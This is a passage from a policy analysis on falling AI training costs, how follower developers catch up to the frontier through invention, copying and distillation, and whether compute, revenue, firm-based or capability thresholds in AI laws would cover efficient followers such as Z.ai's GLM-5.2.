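so the compute needed fell at least 2.9-fold a year.

The true rate is higher because DeepSeek-V3 did more than match GPT-4. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* gives an updated version of the model an ECI score of 136, ten points above GPT-4. As a rough correction using the formula from Ho and colleagues, ten ECI points equal about 0.44 on their scale, and a gain of that size would take about 13 times more compute with GPT-4's recipe. Combined with the 6.4-fold saving, this gives a total saving of about 86-fold over the two years between GPT-4 and the update, or roughly ninefold a year.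 This estimate assumes that the update needed little extra compute, and it is subject to all the uncertainty in k.

Even the corrected figure comes from only one case, and DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient. A less efficient starting model would have made the improvement look larger. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 outscored GPT-4.5 five months after GPT-4.5's release, using less than a hundredth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be an efficiency gain of hundreds of thousands of times, which reflects GPT-4.5's inefficiency more than general progress.

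### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Decoder's *Deepseek's $5.6M Chinese LLM wonder shakes up the AI elite* was typical of headlines that attached a very low price to DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers pre-training and the shorter stages that followed. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips.

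The claim is plausible for what it covers. Denain and Wu's conversion gives a cost of about $4.8 million for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, using their assumptions for low-precision training, a quarter of the chips' peak speed and $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers a single training run, so it is more fairly compared with the rental cost of GPT-4's final run than with the billions OpenAI spends each year as a company. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's run at $40 million, and using cloud prices roughly doubled their estimates on average. If the same holds for GPT-4, renting the computing for its run would have cost about $80 million. DeepSeek-V3's run, 21 months later, was then about 14 times cheaper, which is equivalent to costs falling by a factor of 4.5 per year. Using less compute explains a factor of 6.4, and cheaper or faster computing explains the remaining factor of about two.

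The full cost of developing DeepSeek-V3 was certainly much higher. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute, though that would cover other projects too. Buying the chips would also have cost at least tens of millions of dollars, since Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware costs 10 to 100 times as much as a run. A company that already had chips and experienced staff could have repeated the run for about $5.6 million, but a company with neither could not have built the model for that amount.

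Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* treats DeepSeek's efficiency as one example of a long-running trend. If each dollar of compute buys more capability, leading developers have more reason to spend. The same efficiency gains can therefore make it cheaper to catch up while leading developers spend more to advance the frontier.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

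Someone who downloads a model's weights pays only for the hardware to run it. Epoch AI estimates that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card match the frontier within a year.

The finding is mainly about access. It doesn't mean that a hobbyist can train a model that matches last year's frontier, because the small models usually come from companies with large clusters. The finding also shares the weaknesses of public benchmarks, and Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated it since August 2025.

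Renting access to a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The study attributes this to competition between sellers as well as to better hardware and algorithms, so its figure doesn't measure the fall in training costs.

### Who can reach a fixed level, and who can reach the frontier

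Pilz and colleagues use the falling cost of compute to explain how AI capabilities spread. Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of capability (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). A leader that spends more than everyone else therefore stays ahead, even as other developers reach its earlier level.

Suppose that three leaders can spend $1 billion on a model, ten other companies can spend $50 million, and 200 small laboratories can spend $1 million. Some capability would cost $5 billion to reach at first, and the cost falls tenfold a year. (All of these numbers are invented.)

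| Year | Cost of the capability | Developers that can reach it | Developers that can match that year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 billion | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | $500 million | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $50 million | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | $5 million | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | $500,000 | 213 | 3 |

The number of developers at a fixed level of capability rises in jumps, each time the cost falls enough for another group to afford it. The number at the frontier stays the same because the improvements that lower the cost benefit everyone equally. It could fall if leaders' budgets grow and one of them can't keep up. Cottier and colleagues expected this, warning that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models.

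The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the lag. If a follower can spend a fraction s of what the leader spent, and the cost of matching a model falls by a factor g each year, then

lag in years = ln(1/s) / ln(g).

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 18 months behind if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, with hardware gains included. The lag would be 13 months at sixfold, 9 months at sixteenfold and 6 months at sixtyfold. Measured lags for 2026 are mostly between four and eight months. At the sixfold rate, a follower would need about a third of the leader's budget to be six months behind. So either the main followers spend more on their models than is commonly assumed, or catching up is faster than the sixfold estimate implies, or both.

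The basic model leaves out secrecy and open-weight releases, which both affect who can keep up. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders increasingly keep their methods secret, so efficiency gains may reach followers late or not at all, which would lengthen the lag. Open-weight releases have the opposite effect because they give a capability to people who could not have paid to train the model.

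Performance can also hit a ceiling. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further spending brought almost no advantage and everyone else could catch up. The frontier and the fixed level are then the same, so the number of developers at the frontier rises as more reach the fixed level. This may happen with particular skills long before general capability. If the skill is dangerous, the leaders' better models may then offer little protection, although Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could still run far more copies of them for defence.

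## How followers have caught up, and what could stop them

Most followers have far less computing power than the developers they follow. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was larger. If each year algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold and a dollar buys 49% more computing, the cost of matching a model falls about ninefold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 13 months behind. But most measured lags for 2026 are shorter, between four and eight months.

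Epoch AI considers three ways followers could make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' ideas, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. For example, if a new method doubles what every developer gets from a chip, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenfold disadvantage.

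### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek is the best-known example of an inventive follower. It developed multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while generating text, and group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and grades several answers to the same question against one another. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings like these. It may also make them more willing to take risks, because their training runs are smaller and a failed one wastes less money.

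Epoch AI doesn't expect followers to offset a tenfold compute shortage through invention, because it thinks leaders are more likely to innovate faster. Leaders have more compute for experiments, and some methods only show their value at large scale. Leaders can also pay more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate performance to compute, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concedes that this record doesn't prove the inventors needed all their compute, but the record gives little reason to expect followers to innovate faster.

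### Copying ideas, and the case of o1

Ideas spread through published papers, gossip and staff who change jobs. Simply knowing that something works also helps, because a company can assign researchers to the problem without worrying that it has no solution.

Academics who knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, built an imitation called RoseTTAFold within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half the compute by Epoch AI's rough estimates.

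Reasoning models are the most important example of the lag between leaders and followers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the 4 × 10^25 it estimates for o1.

The estimate for R1 is fairly solid because DeepSeek built the model on V3, whose training compute is better known. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative. The figure is based on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. In Epoch AI's database, a figure with this label could be wrong by enough to erase the difference in compute between the two models.

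Four months is also a low estimate of how long DeepSeek took to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues put it at 8.5 months. Leading developers may copy methods much faster. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage either. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the trial and error. Leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI acknowledges that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change this conclusion.

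### What distillation can transfer

Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents on distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

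The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's R1, which was the teacher for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Active parameters are those used to process each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
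| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 gets most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options scores 25%. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond but by a hundred times or more on MATH.

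The distillation itself took very little compute. It used about 4 billion tokens, so by the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, one pass with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. But distillation here replaced only the training that teaches a model to reason, and it still needed a base model, Qwen, which Alibaba had already pre-trained. If Alibaba used as many tokens as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, that pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as training R1.

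Epoch AI's evidence on distillation is patchier for a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements may account for some of that. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

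A saving of that size could explain the measured lag. If distillation triples what a follower gets from its compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can do as much as one with three tenths could without distillation. If the cost of matching a model falls ninefold a year, the follower's lag then drops from 13 months to about six and a half.

Other explanations fit just as well. In the July 2026 *Open models recap*, Lambert and his fellow podcaster Florian Brand pointed out that Chinese developers have far fewer customers to serve. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, so a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's total compute and hardly any users could have a fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

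Lambert and Brand also think distillation matters less than it used to. Much of a model's skill now comes from reinforcement learning, and one large run can involve tens of millions of attempts at tasks. Using a rival's best model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. They add that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher. Both want open models to stay legal, which gives them a reason to understate distillation's importance, but Epoch AI agrees that followers still have to do the reinforcement learning themselves.

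### Accusations and replies

American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on a very large scale, in violation of their terms of service. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

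Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that Anthropic made larger accusations in September. Anthropic published the following counts.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
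| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million, in 14 days of July 2026 | September 2026 |

Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, based on Lambert's guess of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. That is 25 times the amount used to distil R1 into Qwen. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its progress. It's unclear whether the jump between February and September reflects more distillation or better detection.

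Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start learning from a new model within a day of its release, and most of the remaining delay is the time the follower takes to train its own model.

Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. Exame reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

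The most specific government accusation concerns Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Researchers quickly objected that he had given no evidence and that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). K3 came out 15 days after Fable's public release, and Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in that time.

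Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds. The interval was 37 days by scaling01's dates, and distillation mostly affects the later stages of training anyway. Neither 15 nor 37 days is enough to pre-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but either would leave time for some late training on Fable's answers.

There is some outside evidence that K3 learned from a Claude model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Lambert and Brand say models pick up this kind of habit from the examples developers use early in post-training. Greenblatt's finding doesn't show which Claude model the examples came from or how much they improved K3.

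The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results on exploit-writing are another sign of distillation from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on few examples of exploit-writing. The argument is plausible for K3 but doesn't generalise well. The American agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet CAISI found its GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capability.

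Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Khaleej Times reported that in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called distillation one factor among several.

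The best evidence on that question comes from what happened when the leaders made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If blocking access delays a model, distillation must have contributed to these companies' progress. But it can't explain all of that progress, because both companies kept releasing strong models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released at the start of that month, had the shortest release-day lag of any flagship on Raschka's list.

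### Developers that fell back or changed course

The clearest example of a developer's exit is Inflection, which largely stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff. xAI stopped being an independent company when it became part of SpaceX, but it kept building models, so the merger did not reduce the number of developers.

Meta fell behind and then recovered, but it moved toward closed models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing for open-source AI. According to Epoch AI, the company later reportedly discussed abandoning the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, and planned to release its next generation closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Muse Spark, which brought Meta to within about two months of the frontier, is a closed model.

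Meta recovered after a hiring spree and with about a million H100-equivalents of compute, so the three routes for followers short of compute explain little of its progress. When a strong open-weight developer like Meta closes its models, the lag between open and closed models can grow even though just as many companies can build strong models.

Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from open models. With ERNIE 4.5, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while openly releasing most of the others, but Lambert and Brand said in July that it had announced open weights for its next big Qwen model.

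### What could lengthen the lag

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers will lag further behind in 2027, mainly because of restricted access to chips. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 750 H100s or the equivalent. A cluster of that size would need about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's assumptions about the H100, so the rule covers almost any single cluster that could train a flagship model in a reasonable time. Operators that already provide such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and the department will decide case by case.

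Moonshot is particularly exposed to losing access to overseas computing power because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A source told Reuters that if the company loses all overseas access, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, with Kimi K4 delayed until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot's lag behind the frontier grows between releases, so doubling the interval to twelve months would add three months to its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the one before. Other developers' releases, or smaller updates like K3.1 Pro, would offset part of that increase for Chinese models as a group.

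The compute gap may widen even without new rules. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. VOA reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the performance gap to grow in the near term. But such forecasts have been wrong before. Lambert had expected the rising cost of training to widen the gap between open and closed models, but by July he thought the opposite was happening.

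Leaders can also keep their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Followers can't distil these models because they can't query them. Lambert and Brand expect the very best models for hacking and drug discovery to become less accessible, while models just behind them become cheap and common. The lag between public releases could then stay short while the leaders' private advantage grows.

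AI may eventually speed up research most at the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on. In April, Epoch AI judged this effect perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to become game-changing within a few years. If it does, the capability gap between leaders and followers could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Followers get some of the same help when they can use a leader's model. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude for its own research into reinforcement learning and model design.

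### What could shorten it

Chinese chips are the main hope for companies affected by the American rules. The Chinese company Meituan said it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on domestic chips, and Lambert and Brand thought this was very likely true. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. But a source told Reuters that the capacity available in China couldn't make up for what Moonshot would lose overseas. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at the level of leading Western developers.

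Open base models let a newcomer skip the most expensive stage of training. Lambert and Brand say companies are already adapting Qwen and GLM models to specialised, high-value tasks, and think that Kimi K3 with further training could match the best closed models in some niches. K3 is hard to work with, since just loading its weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. This route also depends on other companies continuing to release strong open models.

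In July the two expected an American company, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection, to join the leading open-model developers by late November. By Raschka's measurements in December, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon and was almost twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one.

Staff who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from the leading companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, and leading companies regularly hire from smaller rivals. Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably help American and European followers more than Chinese ones.

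A pause at the leading laboratories would shorten the lag, but the measured lag would not fall right away. If followers are five months behind and the leaders stop improving their models for two months while the followers keep their usual pace, the score gap starts to shrink at once. The measured lag stays at five months until the followers reach the level at which the leaders stopped, which happens five months after the pause began. It then falls to three months. Followers that rely on distillation would gain less, because they would have no new models to learn from during the pause.

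## What rising counts and short lags mean for rules aimed at a few developers

The laws already in force rely on the leading developers being few and well ahead, but nobody knows yet whether followers will be closer to the frontier or further from it in 2027. The argument for such laws assumes that few firms can build frontier models, that supervising those firms covers most of the danger, and that everyone else catches up late enough for society to prepare.

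In a working paper, Caputo (2025) describes how regulators expected rules aimed at a few developers to work. Large training runs need so many chips that a government can see which companies are scaling up, and past results roughly predict how capable the next model will be. Governments can then prepare for that model, and the burden of regulation falls on big companies that can bear it. Caputo doubts that this will last, because developers now get more of their gains from methods other than larger pre-training runs.

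### How the premises hold up

The evidence best supports the premise that few firms can build frontier models. Only three companies had held the ECI record by May 2026, and eight were within 10 points of it. A regulator could supervise eight firms, or even the 16 that appear on either the compute or the capability list. The number of models is harder to manage. Kumar and Manning warn in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that governments may hire too few staff or burden too many companies if they underestimate how many models a threshold will cover.

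The premise that supervising those firms covers the danger is weaker. Some developers have come close to the frontier with less compute than the legal thresholds, and six of the 16 appear in none of the voluntary records. Open weights are a bigger problem. Clark observes that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies running closed models. Such companies can filter dangerous requests or check who their customers are. Once Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, any organisation with enough chips could run the model without those checks.

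Most lags measured in 2026 are between four and eight months, so the premise about time fails for any preparation that takes years, though it may hold for preparations that take weeks.

In 2026, several of the developers the law is most likely to miss are only months behind the frontier. This would be a less serious problem if the law covered followers well, or if the lag were long enough for society to prepare before uncovered developers caught up.

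### Z.ai as a test case

A strong follower can fall below the revenue threshold in state laws. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in California and New York.

The revenue threshold probably doesn't matter here, because a developer whose training runs all stay below 10^26 FLOP isn't a "frontier developer" in either state, whatever it earns. There is no public estimate of GLM-5.2's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released six months earlier, used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of 10. GLM-5.2 would have needed 23 times as much to reach the American and Korean threshold, so it is very unlikely to trigger those duties.

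It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because 2.3 times GLM-4.7's compute would have been enough. Z.ai could determine this from its own records. If GLM-5.2 is below the threshold, the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk. Without that designation, Z.ai would have only the lower-tier duties, such as a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

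A start-up in San Francisco with the same revenue and model as Z.ai would also have no duties under SB 53, so none of this depends on Z.ai being Chinese.

Jurisdiction is a separate obstacle. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to a model that a developer trains and offers only in another country. But anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, as CAISI did for its tests, so the EU could argue that Z.ai offers the model in Europe. The EU would still have to get a company in Beijing to respond, and no order could recall copies people have already downloaded.

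CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle such risks, but Z.ai is very probably exempt.

### Moving the compute threshold

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that frontier AI rules in different places give developers largely the same duties, such as assessing risks and publishing safety policies, but differ in what they govern. Most proposals for fixing the gaps are therefore about who or what should trigger those duties.

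Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter. A cloud provider can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing trade secrets, and developers can't easily evade the filter because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler oppose using compute to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, because it is too crude a proxy for risk.

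Sara Hooker, who wrote an influential critique of compute thresholds while leading the research lab Cohere For AI, thinks compute is a poor basis for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". It also lists ways to get a capable model without crossing a threshold, including distillation and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. A crude filter can still be useful if it is used only to select models for closer examination.

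Raising a fixed threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Heim and Koessler see good reasons to raise it if models just above the line turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing means the rules start to cover start-ups and academics who can't afford to comply. But a higher threshold would miss even more of the efficient followers.

Better algorithms make a model of a given size more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let more developers build dangerous models, which makes a lower threshold more expensive to enforce. Covering dangerous models and regulating only a few developers already require very different thresholds. For the EU's threshold to mark the same capability in August 2026 as it did when the AI Act entered into force two years earlier, it would have had to fall from 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improves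 threefold a year, or to about 3 × 10^23 if it improves sixfold. To stay at one tenth of the largest known run, it would have had to rise to 5 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold. If society gets better at handling a given capability, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. They also think the AI Act may confuse two issues by telling the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency". Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute more dangerous.

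Leaving the threshold unchanged also changes the policy as frontier models use more compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as frontier models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered those models, while the American threshold of 10^26 covered only larger ones, which didn't exist yet. If the frontier now runs from one tenth of Grok 4's compute up to all of it, the American threshold is within that range and the EU's is below it, though the EU never decided to set a threshold below the frontier. Heim and Koessler described such a threshold as very cautious, but possibly justified if society adapts too slowly.

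A frontier-relative threshold would avoid this drift. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, recommends dynamic thresholds over static ones. But Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would cover 6 to 35 models a year (90% interval), a wide range for anyone planning how many staff to hire.

The main objection to a relative threshold is that a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model trained with half as much compute as the current record falls below a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run after a year. A follower that matches it later may never be covered. A relative threshold also depends on compute figures that leading developers keep secret, so a regulator would have to collect them and announce the threshold.

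Training-compute thresholds work poorly for models that use a lot of compute after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its operator uses enough compute on each answer. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more compute. A threshold that counted this compute would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know in advance.

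### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should cover companies, whatever models they build. In their example, the law would cover a company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

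One reason for the proposal is that legislators would no longer have to define training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed run counts twice if the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that designs a much more efficient successor, which might be more dangerous but fall below the compute threshold.

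Another reason is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where poor management can quickly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate them one at a time.

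Companies also change more slowly than models. A spending trigger would probably have covered Meta both when it fell behind and when it recovered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some firms to try to avoid their rule by splitting spending among subsidiaries. They think courts could handle this, since other areas of law already treat related companies as one, and the tactic would be obvious with so few firms involved. They take more seriously the objection that their rule covers too little. Regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the developers of such models.

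They also discuss a hybrid in which one large model brings the whole company under the rules. This could close the gap in the Z.ai case. Epoch AI estimates that the company's older GLM-4-Plus used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is right, a trigger at that level would cover Z.ai, and so would cover GLM-5.2 however little compute it took.

### Filters based on revenue or capability

A revenue filter protects start-ups from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford to build. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its revenue for the previous year. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028, two years after GLM-5.2 came out.

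The filter is also less likely to cover open-weight developers. A developer earns less from a model that other companies can run for free, so the developers whose releases are hardest to control may be among the last to reach the threshold.

The most direct way to bring a strong follower under the rules is to designate models by capability. The EU already allows this, and presumes that a model has a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That threshold may not help much with open-weight models, because companies can download them without registering with anyone.

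In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body whose tests would help define which models count as frontier. Clark reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that legal requirements would follow if the tests worked. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Either body would need a way to test models from developers that don't want to take part.

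Capability tests have weaknesses as a trigger for legal duties. Heim and Koessler point out that testers can easily miss a capability, that a company can make its model underperform, and that nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new duties.

Timing is especially important for open weights because they can't be made private again after release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. Earlier testing is possible. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before releasing the weights, and the British and American institutes published preliminary results four days before the weights could be downloaded. But the institutes had no power to delay the release.

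### Light duties for many, heavy duties for few

If it's hard to find one good threshold, a law can have several. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for simple duties such as registration. If such a threshold covers too many developers, some companies that legislators didn't intend to cover have to fill in a form, but the government learns who is building large models. A ban on releasing certain models would need much more careful criteria.

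Heim and Koessler's proposal is similar. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test its model. The test results would help determine which safeguards are needed. The developer might have to take precautions in the meantime, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

A drawback of broad registration rules is that they could divert attention. Cohere warns in its primer that safety staff could be pulled away from more immediate harms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that broad rules would distract regulators from the most advanced systems. Registration alone also would not stop a dangerous release. Özcan and colleagues would add a requirement that developers release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They note that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider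 too dangerous to release.

The table applies each option to GLM-5.2, on the assumption that the law reaches Z.ai at all.

| Option | Would it cover GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|
| Raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP | Very unlikely, as this is 23 times GLM-4.7's estimated compute |
| One tenth of the largest known training run | Unlikely, as this is 11 times GLM-4.7's estimated compute |
| Firm spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Unlikely, as this is more than nine times Z.ai's 2025 revenue |
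| Firm has ever trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is right |
| Firm's revenue exceeds $500 million | Not before 2028 at the current rate of growth |
| Designation by capability | Yes, if a regulator tests it and the bar is no higher than the frontier of six months earlier |
| Light duties from 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

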